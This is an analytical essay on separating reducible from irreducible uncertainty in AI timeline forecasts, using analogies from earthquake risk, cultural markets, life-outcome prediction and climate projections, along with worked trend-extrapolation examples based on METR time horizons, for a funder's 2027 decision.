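Engineers have faced the same problem with earthquakes and bridge failures. In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The same uncertainty can be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another. One reading of their paper, published in ICLR Blogposts, is that the choice of label is ultimately subjective and tells other people which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

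They think the label matters, because a modeller who gets it wrong may treat related events as independent. In the lottery model, the chance of arrival next year is 12.5%, the average of the two possible rates, 5% and 20%. After five years without an arrival, someone who took 12.5% to be a known rate would still give 12.5% for the sixth year, but someone who remembered that the rate was unknown would give about 9.5%. The second figure is lower because five years without an arrival reduce the probability that the rate is 20% from 50% to 30%.

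National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, written by a panel reviewing methods for estimating earthquake risk, gives a real case much like the lottery and the road. For a site in the eastern United States, analysts can either treat earthquakes as random events with a constant average rate or model a set of faults whose number, positions and stresses are unknown. So little is known about the faults that both models give about the same average hazard and total uncertainty, but far more of that uncertainty is epistemic in the fault model.

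The choice of model can affect what people build. Analysts often draw a range of hazard curves to represent epistemic uncertainty, and some engineers design to the median curve instead of the mean. Changing the model shifts the median but leaves the mean about the same, so a building's strength could depend on what the panel calls an "essentially arbitrary choice". The panel concluded that the classification was ambiguous unless one accepted that all uncertainty was epistemic.

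Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, write about predicting people's lives, but their argument also applies to AI. They divide prediction error into four parts. Three are epistemic and come from poor measurement of the inputs, poor measurement of the outcome, and a model that relates them badly. The fourth is aleatoric and would remain after unlimited human progress. We can't know how large the fourth part is, or how close current predictions are to the limit, because we can't tell which measurements and methods will become possible. Yan and Rahal therefore want researchers to say only how predictable something is with current data and technology.

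Improving a forecast proves that some of its uncertainty was reducible, but failing to improve it doesn't prove that the rest is irreducible, because the forecasters may have looked in the wrong place. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI timelines are inherently unpredictable. It matters much less to a funder who must decide by a set date and only has to estimate what the available studies would reveal by then.

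Yan and Rahal also note that the size of the aleatoric part depends on the question being asked. A person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now, and predicting whether somebody will have a child is a different problem from predicting when they will have one.

### What the decision-theoretic definition needs

The definition based on expected loss can apply to an event that happens once, because it relies on the forecaster's beliefs about the outcome and the future evidence together. The lottery and road forecasters make the same forecast of the arrival date but disagree about how that date is related to what a study would find, so they can also disagree about whether the study is worth buying.

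A forecaster who can't choose between the models can average over them. Suppose they think each is 50% likely, and a thorough study would show which is right. If the road model is right, the study would also reveal the distance, leaving no variance. If the lottery model is right, it would also reveal the rate, leaving an average variance of 200. The expected remaining variance is 100 out of 256, so 61% of the uncertainty is reducible, and calculating this doesn't require the event to happen more than once.

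The earthquake panel reached a similar position from practical experience. A rational person should bet the same way on a coin before it is tossed and after it has landed unseen, even though the uncertainty is labeled aleatory before the toss and epistemic after it. But it can matter how far the estimated hazard might move during a building's life. If a later study raises the estimate above a legal limit, the owner has to pay for expensive strengthening, while a lower estimate saves the owner little. The owner should therefore care how much of the total uncertainty future research might explain, which is close to what decision theorists mean by the reducible part.

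The panel suggested using the current differences between experts' own average estimates as a rough guide to how far a shared forecast might move. For the August forecasts of the Automated Coder, the method would use the 26 months between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's. The panel admitted that the method is weak because it assumes that new evidence will prove one of the present experts right.

The decision-theoretic definition makes the split subjective. The 61% figure depends on giving each model 50%, and another forecaster could give one of them 90% and get a different share without making a logical error. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend checking such beliefs against something external, either the true outcome or a trusted reference distribution. Forecasts of AI's arrival can only be checked against a single true outcome, since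 there will be no reference distribution.

The milestone arrives only once, but a forecaster can revise their timeline many times before then, which allows some checking. Someone who expects each report in a series to move their mean date by about a year can see whether the reports do so. This tests their beliefs about the evidence, but it cannot show that the remaining uncertainty is irreducible. A forecaster with a long record of well-judged revisions might still be wrong about the last period before the milestone.

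### Parallel worlds and withheld answers

Sociologists have the same difficulty with hit songs. We observe only one history, so nobody can tell whether a hit would become one again if history were rerun. Salganik, Dodds and Watts created several histories in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

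The researchers randomly assigned some participants to choose songs without knowing what anyone else had downloaded. They put the others into eight separate "worlds", where people could see how many times each song had been downloaded by earlier visitors to their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order, and the second listed them with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices more noticeable.

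A song's share of downloads differed more between the worlds than between random halves of the group who chose independently, and the differences between worlds were larger in the second experiment. The best songs, as judged by the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Similar crowds choosing from the same songs had produced different hits, so the researchers concluded that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this unpredictability.

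In terms of the law of total variance, the differences between worlds for the same song estimate the variance that remains after someone knows everything about the song and the kind of people choosing. With eight worlds, the researchers could measure this variance instead of deriving it from a model. But the variance is irreducible only relative to that knowledge. Someone who also watched the first few hundred downloads in a particular world would probably have predicted that world's hits much better.

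The Fragile Families Challenge used many people's lives in place of repeated runs of the same history. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave researchers data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. Researchers had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Teams received the outcomes for half of the families to train their models, and the organisers kept the rest for scoring.

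The 160 teams did badly. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, the best entries reduced squared error by about 20% for school grades and material hardship, and by about 5% for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth.

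The Challenge showed how little a large number of capable people could predict from one rich dataset. That is useful to know, but it doesn't establish that 80% or 95% of the uncertainty about these lives is irreducible. Princeton Insights' *How predictable are life trajectories?* (2020) reports that the organisers were still asking whether the survey had missed important variables or whether lives are just hard to predict. Yan and Rahal favour caution because newer work, using sources such as administrative records and essays written by children, is beginning to predict some life outcomes well.

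### What could stand in for repetition in AI

AI forecasters want a set of cases that are similar enough to the next arrival to learn from, and separate enough from each other to count as more than one. The obvious candidates meet one requirement well and the other badly.

Several companies are trying to automate AI research, and each could reach the Automated Coder milestone on its own date, which would give forecasters several very similar cases to compare. But the companies read the same papers, hire each other's staff, buy similar chips and copy whatever works, so they are more like visitors to a single Music Lab world than like eight separate worlds. If the arrival dates at five companies had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, a forecaster would learn about as much about the average date from them as from 1.1 independent cases. The gaps between the companies' dates would help predict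 how soon the second company will follow the first, but they would be much less useful for judging whether the whole industry could have arrived ten years earlier or later.

Subfields of AI offer more cases, many with known outcomes. Programs overtook the best human players at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and forecasters can check how well earlier trends would have predicted each date. These projects used fairly different methods, so one success didn't guarantee the other. Such independence is rarer now that a single general model can bring advances in mathematics, programming and translation in the same month. The choice of cases may also be biased toward successes, since people remember the subfields where AI overtook humans and forget those where it hasn't yet. And winning at Go did not speed up research on Go programs the way automating AI research might speed up AI research.

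Past technologies are more numerous and more independent, and their histories include complete failures as well as long delays. Forecasters can measure how far past trends in cost or performance went wrong, as they do with the random-walk model of technology. But they also have to decide which technologies to compare with AI. *On Individual Risk* discusses a testing company's estimate that people with certain mutations have up to an 87% risk of breast cancer by age 70, a figure the actor Angelina Jolie took as her own risk. Doctors at least have many patients with those mutations. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons gives a different spread of dates from comparing it with electricity or fusion power, and forecasters have no agreed way to choose between them.

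Even a perfect list might be the wrong thing to use close to the event. The earthquake panel noted that a long record can supply a sensible rate for large earthquakes, but the near-term risk depends heavily on the present condition of the crust near the site. Likewise, a forecaster deciding in early 2027 can probably learn more from the current state of AI research than from the average delay of past inventions.

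Researchers could also run a small version of the Music Lab by giving separate teams of AI agents the same unsolved research problem, tools and computing budget, keeping the teams from communicating, and recording how long each takes. They could use the spread in those times to estimate how much luck in research affects the waiting time for one problem and one starting point. Repeating this with problems of different sizes would help show whether luck averages out when a project depends on more discoveries. However, the teams would all use the same underlying model, and the experiment wouldn't measure luck in investment, politics or war.

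## Fixing the milestone, the loss, the date and the human choices

Before dividing the uncertainty in a timeline forecast into reducible and irreducible parts, a forecaster has to specify a milestone, a loss function and a decision date, and decide how to treat events that depend on human decisions, such as pauses and investment slumps. Each of these choices can change the size of the reducible part, even if no one has learned anything new about AI.

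### The milestone

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, the median date for advanced AI depended heavily on the wording of the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the median as 2047 for machines that beat people at every possible task without help, and 2116 for the full automation of every human job. Machines that beat people at every possible task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports another oddity in the same survey. The median answers gave a 25% chance of the first milestone by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

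Some uncertainty in a forecast comes from the wording of the question, and better evidence about AI won't remove it. Suppose a forecaster thinks a question has two equally likely meanings. Their mean date is 2030 under one and 2040 under the other, with a standard deviation of 5 years in each case. By the law of total variance, the overall variance is 25 + 25, or 50. Half of this is definitional uncertainty, which the question's author could remove by adding a sentence. Benchmarks and surveys can reduce only the other half.

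A test score, such as an eight-hour time horizon, is easy to check, but it is hard to say which score would matter to the funder. The AI Futures Project prefers to define milestones by real work, and has mostly replaced "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) with narrower terms. Its model makes the Automated Coder precise by limiting it to 5% of the company's computing power. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), requires AI to match the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. In the model, this means it could automate 95% of American remote jobs after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources.

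Forecasters can also let people decide whether a milestone has been reached. In a 2022 tournament that Rose Hadshar describes, AGI would count as having arrived when the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirmed that it had. The Forecasting Research Institute now uses a majority of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the group behind its 2026 survey. This guarantees an answer, but the forecast is then partly about opinion. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noticed this problem in another of the panel's questions, which covered slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panelists had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match to reality, but the institute had reported their answers as the probability that each scenario would happen. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose rapid progress need not think it has a 30% chance of happening. The institute agreed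 to correct its description of the results.

In spring 2026 the published forecasts looked very far apart. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave medians for the Automated Coder of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland), while LEAP's median expert gave 2050 for AGI. LEAP's bar is higher than automating coding. A commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. (A footnote to the institute's summary describes something different, a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

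Keeping Lifland's beliefs and changing the milestone gives one estimate of how much of the gap between 2030 and 2050 comes from the definition. TED-AI is the closest match to LEAP's AGI, though it is stricter in requiring top-expert performance and looser in that 95% of remote jobs is enough. TED-AI comes before superintelligence, which Lifland thought 60% likely to follow the Automated Coder within three years, so his median for TED-AI should be no later than about 2033. On his beliefs, the harder milestone explains at most about three of the twenty years.

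The definition accounts for a larger share of the gap if we start from the experts' beliefs. LEAP also asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The best AI at the time could do tasks of an hour and a half, and the median expert expected eight hours by 2030, which implies a doubling roughly every 21 months. Kokotajlo guessed in April that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of a year. At the experts' pace, growing from eight hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take until about 2044, so the definition would account for the remaining six years of the gap. This estimate is crude because the medians for two questions need not describe any one expert. The panel also expected faster growth at first, to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and slower growth after that. Using the slower pace would move the 2044 date later,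 so the definition would account for less of the gap.

So most of the gap seems to come from differences in belief. The eight-hour question shows this most clearly because everyone was forecasting the same thing. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's doubling times (4 and 4.5 months) imply a date of early 2027. For AGI, the experts gave a 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 that it exists. Including that chance moves their median from 2050 to about 2057, which widens the gap.

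*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts across all its questions to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Clearer questions might remove some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it.

### The loss function

Which single year a forecaster should name depends on the loss function. If only an exact hit counts, the best choice is the most likely year, which was 2027 for Kokotajlo and colleagues when they published their scenario. The median is best if the loss is the number of years by which the forecast misses, and the mean is best if the loss is the square of that number. The mean is usually the latest of the three when the distribution has a long right tail.

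The decision a forecast informs also affects which studies look worth funding. Suppose a funder thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032, 2040 or 2060. An inside look at the leading companies would show whether it will arrive in 2028, and a study of long-run limits on chips and energy would show whether it will arrive in 2060. The funder must choose between fast grants and building capacity, which would start to produce results in 2031. Building capacity loses 8 units if the milestone arrives before then, and fast grants lose 5 if it arrives later. Without either study, building capacity is the better choice, with an expected loss of 2 units compared with 3.75 for fast grants. Only the inside look could change that choice, so only it could be worth funding for this decision.

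| Study | Fall in expected squared error (from 152) | Fall in expected log loss (from 2 bits) | Fall in expected decision loss (from 2 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside look at companies | 48 | 0.81 | 2 |
| Long-run limits | 133 | 0.81 | 0 |

The long-run study scores far better than the inside look on squared error and the same on log loss, but only the inside look helps the funder decide. The long-run study can't change the decision because, even if it ruled out 2060, the chance of arrival in 2028 would rise only from 25% to 33%, and fast grants are better only above 5/13, or about 38%.

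Squared error is easy to explain, but dates in the far tail dominate it. It also breaks down if the milestone might never arrive, because "never" has no distance in years from 2040. Log loss can score a forecast that gives "never" its own probability, so it is a reasonable default for a research group whose readers face many different decisions. But when the forecast covers separate years, log loss scores a near miss no better than a distant one. The loss from a wrong decision is the right measure for a funder with one decision to make, even though the funder has to guess the size of that loss and other people may have little use for the result. Squared error would lead this funder to spend money on learning about 2060 when the decision depends on the next four years.

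### The decision date

The reducible part shrinks as the decision approaches because less evidence can still arrive. Suppose a forecaster's variance is 50 and a new study of coding uplift appears every six months. Unlimited studies would remove 36 of that variance, and n studies would remove 36 × n/(n + 2) on average. If the decision is two years away, four studies can arrive in time and will remove an expected 24. The expected reduction falls to 18 with one year left, 12 with six months left, and zero once the last study has come out. Evidence may become more informative close to the milestone, so the last study could remove more variance than this formula gives.

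The date to write down is the day the funder has to commit the money or, if the funder can postpone that day, the last day on which waiting does more good than harm. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people mean by "timelines". One is the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point is the latest the date can usefully be, because evidence that arrives afterwards can't help with any decision about AI.

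Some plans have no single date. The newsletter Multiplier considers someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective, with no benefit after 2036. A forecast reduced to its median, with transformative AI arriving at the end of 2033, gives a tie, because seven ordinary years of work before then would equal five improved ones.

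The newsletter then estimates how the importance of decisions about AI is distributed over time, using rough figures from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt: 15% falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Starting work at once scores 60 points, while taking the degree scores 1.4 × 45, or 63. But one person may have more influence if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will be working on the problem. The newsletter therefore triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of those after 2036 to a third, which gives starting at once 87 points and the degree about 60. The new weights reverse the answer without any new information about when AI will arrive, though the author admits they could be totally wrong.

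A funder that sets the decision date too late will see value in studies that finish only after the money is spent, while one that sets it too early will dismiss evidence it could have waited for.

### Pauses, export controls and slumps

A government pause, tighter export controls on chips or a collapse in investment could each delay a milestone by years. These events depend on decisions that people haven't made yet, so the uncertainty about them is separate from luck in research and from ignorance about how hard the technical problems are.

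Climate scientists have a similar difficulty, because future temperatures depend on how much greenhouse gas people emit. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) divided the uncertainty into three parts. They took 15 climate models, each run with high, medium and low emissions, and fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 predictions. The deviations from the curves measured internal variability, the climate's natural fluctuations. The spread between different models' curves under the same emissions measured model uncertainty, and the spread between the average curves for the three emissions levels measured scenario uncertainty. They assumed the three were independent and added the variances.

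For the first decade ahead, internal variability made up 40–60% of total uncertainty in most regions. Model uncertainty was the largest source almost everywhere by the fourth decade, and scenario uncertainty was the largest over much of the globe by the ninth. Hawkins and Sutton thought better ocean observations could reduce the uncertainty from internal variability for about a decade, after which chaos would prevent further gains. They thought better models could help at every lead time. Climate science could not reduce scenario uncertainty.

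Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, repeated the exercise with two later generations of models. The global average shares for temperature were:

| Decade ahead | Internal variability, newest models | Model uncertainty, newest models | Scenario uncertainty, newest models | Scenario uncertainty, previous models |
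|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 40% | 2% | 31% |
| Fourth | 9% | 65% | 26% | 65% |
| Eighth | 1% | 45% | 54% | 74% |

Both generations of climate models covered a similar range of emissions, but differences between scenarios accounted for 65% of the uncertainty in the fourth decade in the older generation and 26% in the newer one. The newer models disagreed more about how strongly the climate responds, so the uncertainty that research is supposed to reduce had grown. Their scenarios also began to diverge in 2014 instead of 2005, which left less time for them to spread apart.

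Even a correct calculation of the scenario share would be hard to interpret. The decision-theoretic split needs probabilities, but as Lehner and colleagues point out, emissions scenarios are what-ifs with no probabilities attached. Taking a simple variance across them treats them as equally likely, and adding a more extreme scenario would increase the share even if nobody's beliefs changed.

The method can also count chance variation as model uncertainty. Lehner and colleagues tested it on repeated runs of a single model, treating each run as a different model. The true model uncertainty was zero, but for temperatures in the British Isles the method's error could reach half of the total uncertainty. AI forecasters have only one history to study, so they are at least as likely to mistake a lucky breakthrough for evidence that the problem was easy.

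The three parts have useful counterparts in AI: luck in research, uncertainty about how hard the problem is, and human choices. But each part's share of the uncertainty in climate forecasts doesn't carry over. Hawkins and Sutton's three emissions paths gave nearly identical temperatures for about 25 years because the climate responds slowly. In AI, by contrast, an order to stop training large models could delay a milestone immediately, so human choices may account for much of the uncertainty even in a two-year forecast.

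### Assuming a policy or giving it a probability

The AI Futures Project assumes that no substantial deliberate slowdown happens, but its model allows for shortages of investment, chips and energy. Export controls are hard to classify under this distinction because governments impose them deliberately, but their effect is to restrict the supply of chips.

A forecaster can instead give each policy a probability and average over them. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 45% chance of arrival before 2031 if nobody pauses AI development, and a 10% chance if somebody does. Fast grants are better than building capacity if the chance of arrival before 2031 is above 38%, so the funder should choose them if a pause is ruled out. But if a pause is 25% likely, the overall chance is 0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 36%, and building capacity is better. If a report on the politics then convinced the funder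 that a pause was only 15% likely, the overall chance would rise to about 40% and fast grants would be better. Policy uncertainty can therefore be reducible too, although the evidence has to come from people who study governments.

A minister deciding whether to order a pause needs separate forecasts with and without one, because averaging over their own decision would make no sense. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* includes such conditional policy forecasts among its methods. A funder with little influence over governments should average over whether a pause happens and over possible levels of investment. Forecasters can already give probabilities for investment. The survey in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covered technology companies' valuations and the building of very large data centres.

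Conditional forecasts have their own problems. If a slowdown happens, nobody can score a forecast that assumed there would be none. The condition may also be vague, since a six-week delay for safety tests might or might not count as "substantial". Finally, governments are probably more likely to impose a pause if AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so the futures without a pause are a biased sample in which slow progress is more common. A forecast for those futures should therefore be somewhat later than a forecast of what would happen if governments ruled out a pause.

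### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some of the people making these decisions read the forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their scenario aimed for accuracy and was not a recommendation, but they also hoped to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". In their November update, Lifland and colleagues went further, calling for an urgent pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. If readers act on that advice, the milestones will probably arrive later than the forecast dates. A short timeline could also make them arrive sooner by attracting investment or persuading companies to race.

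Suppose the chance of arrival before 2031 would be 60% if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast causes enough caution to lower the chance by half a point. Publishing 60% then lowers the true chance to 30%. Publishing 40% lowers it to 40%, so 40% is the only forecast that remains correct after people react to it. At least one such forecast exists whenever small changes in the forecast have only small effects on the true chance.

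But governments may react more abruptly. Suppose a government will order a pause if the published chance is above 50%, and a pause would cut the true chance from 60% to 20%. Any forecast above 50% makes the true chance 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 60%, so no single number can be right. The forecaster can instead publish two conditional forecasts, 60% without a pause and 20% with one, and neither becomes wrong when the government reacts. This is a good reason to use conditional forecasts, despite their drawbacks, when policymakers will read them.

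### The funder's four choices

For the decision due in early 2027, the funder could write:

- Milestone: the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, as the AI Futures Project defines it. Three named researchers with inside access will judge whether it has happened.
- Loss: 8 units for building capacity if the milestone arrives before 2031, and 5 for fast grants if it arrives later. A study is worth buying only if it could move the probability of early arrival across 38%.
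- Date: 1 March 2027. Evidence counts only if the funder can read it by then.
- Human choices: average over pauses, export controls and investment slumps, with a written probability for each. Record the no-pause forecast separately, so that the funder can compare it with the AI Futures Project's.

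## Splitting a trend extrapolation

The simplest forecast the funder could split is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of AI time horizons. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale because every doubling adds the same height.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the larger set, which has 228 tasks in 79 families. The tasks range from looking up a fact to work that takes a person up to 30 hours. Engineers usually make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable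 times and relied on an expert's figure.

Each AI agent then attempts each task about six times. If p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time, METR's original method fits this curve separately for each AI:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

The chance of success is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power a/b. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

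The curve averages over tasks that differ a great deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Release dates play no part in the fit, so the method does not force the trend to be a straight line. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity on a finite date. The exponential trend fitted much better than either.

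### The November 2026 trend

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update, which includes some tasks far longer than those in the earlier set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth each year.

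*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The new figure is about 110 days.

The error bars on a single model can be very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to 13 months of progress at the current pace. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could already do nearly all of the tasks. Few very long tasks remained to distinguish a good agent from a better one, and METR had more often guessed how long those would take a human.

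The slope is more certain than the level. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on its larger task set, the new horizons mostly fell within the old intervals. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

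An error that multiplies every horizon by 2.3 doesn't change the slope, but it shifts the date of reaching a fixed horizon by about four months. Stronger engineers may also have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the slope. ErnestScribbler needs more data from METR to check this.

AI time horizons are getting harder to measure, partly because timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. Four attempts at a one-month task take four months of skilled work. At the current pace, the AI time horizon would grow tenfold before the first person finished a one-year task.

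Much of AI research also has no automatic test of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of METR's new tasks, in which models had to design evaluations of AI. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Over the past year the best models have progressed from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two such grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

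### Future shocks and an estimated trend

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a way to estimate how wrong a straight-line forecast is likely to be. It models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, and the same model works for the logarithm of a time horizon. Each month the logarithm rises by a fixed amount plus a random shock with standard deviation s. The shocks are permanent, so a positive shock in one month raises the starting point for every later month.

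A forecaster with m months of data estimates the trend as the average monthly change, then multiplies it by h to forecast h months ahead. The forecast can go wrong because of the h shocks still to come, whose variances add up to s²h. It can also go wrong because the estimated trend is off. The average of m monthly changes has a variance of s²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same error h times, which multiplies that variance by h². In total:

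variance = s²(h + h²/m)

Suppose the evidence source is an ever longer record of the same series. The second term shrinks toward zero as m grows, so it is the reducible part under squared error. The first term would remain even for someone who knew the trend exactly. The reducible share is h/(m + h). With 24 months of data, this share is 33% for a forecast 12 months ahead, 50% at 24 months and 71% at 60 months.

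So distant forecasts look more reducible than near ones. Good and bad shocks partly cancel over five years, while a mistake about the trend pushes the same way every month. (Farmer and Lafond multiply the whole expression by another factor because s also has to be estimated. It is about 1.1 for 24 months of data and doesn't affect the shares.)

### Fifty-three past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by using data up to various past dates to forecast later costs that were already known. Their 53 technologies included transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They estimated each trend from only five years of changes and made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. When they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated, the errors grew with the forecasting distance roughly as the model implied, and errors from very different technologies fitted the same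 distribution.

This is good evidence that a simple trend forecast can come with reliable error bars. It is weaker evidence about trends that stop, which is the failure a funder would worry about most. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the full record. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which got more expensive, and a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out.

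Costs also have a steadier unit than AI ability does. Lewis (2026) complains in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found an example in METR's data, where tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They see no reason why longer tasks should keep the nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty. The line could steepen or flatten at horizons of months because of the tasks, even if the pace of AI research stayed the same.

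Adding another kind of data might reduce the error that remains even with a longer record, and production figures are the obvious choice. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tried Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to how much of it the world has produced instead of to the date. Wright's law did only slightly better than the random walk with drift, so the production figures removed very little of the error. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

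### A trend that can change

The formula assumes that the true trend never changes. Suppose instead that it takes a small random step every month, with variance q. A step that happens k months before the target date affects k months of growth, so it contributes qk² to the variance. Adding these up over h months gives about qh³/3, which grows faster than either of the other terms. (Farmer and Lafond mention in a footnote that a varying trend can easily do this.)

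Let q be 0.01s², so that a typical step in the trend is a tenth the size of a typical monthly shock. For simplicity, keep the term for the estimated trend as it was. In units of s², with 24 months of data, the variance is then:

| Months ahead | Future shocks | Error in estimated trend | Future changes in trend | Reducible share, fixed trend | Reducible share, changing trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
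| 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 33% | 25% |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 46 | 50% | 26% |
| 60 | 60 | 150 | 720 | 71% | 16% |

At five years the reducible share falls from 71% to 16%, even though the data and the trend line are the same, because past data don't include future changes in the trend.

Even 16% is too high. When a trend wanders, data from old months are a poor guide to the current trend, so lengthening the record soon stops helping. With these numbers, an infinitely long record would still leave a variance of about 0.095s² in the estimate of today's trend, more than twice the s²/24 that the table assumes.

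Two years of data provide little evidence about which model is right. A forecaster could compare average monthly growth in the first year with that in the second, but this gives only one difference, and its expected size is similar under both models. The two averages will typically differ by 0.41s if the trend is fixed, because of shocks alone, and by 0.50s if it wanders.

The trend does appear to have changed over the longer record, since the doubling time fell from 210 days to 110, nearly doubling monthly growth. But this might have been a single jump, perhaps from the expansion of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), followed by another steady trend. We can't infer much from one jump about how often to expect others.

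Evidence from past technologies doesn't settle the matter, because its implications depend on how a month in AI compares with a month in the chemical industry. If the two are equivalent, trends that wandered this much relative to their shocks would have made Farmer and Lafond's errors at 20 years roughly forty times what the fixed-trend formula gives, and they would have noticed. If a month in AI is more like a year in chemicals, the equivalent wandering would have added only about a quarter to the formula's figure, which they could easily have missed.

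The funder can decide whether to wait without resolving this. Although the two models give very different long-run splits, they give similar values for the three months of data that will arrive between early December 2026 and the decision on 1 March 2027. If the trend is fixed, those data should cut the variance of a forecast for December 2031 by about 16%. If the trend wanders, and the forecaster appropriately gives recent months more weight, the expected cut is about 12%.

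### From a level to a date

These variances describe how far the horizon might be from the line on a given date. To turn them into uncertainty about when the horizon reaches a given length, the forecaster can multiply the error in doublings by the doubling time.

Suppose s is 0.3 doublings. Two years ahead, the typical error is then 2.1 doublings (about 7 months) with a fixed trend and 2.9 doublings (about 10 months) with a changing one. Five years ahead, the errors are 16 and 33 months. The value of s is a guess and may be low. For the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, a typical yearly shock was about three-quarters of a typical year's improvement. The same ratio here would make s about 0.7, which would more than double the date errors but leave the reducible shares unchanged.

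Error in measuring today's horizon matters mostly for near-term forecasts. Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.9 doublings. If the trend is fixed and s is 0.3, this error would account for about a third of the variance one year ahead but only 4% five years ahead. A funder interested in 2031 therefore has little reason to pay for narrower error bars on the latest model.

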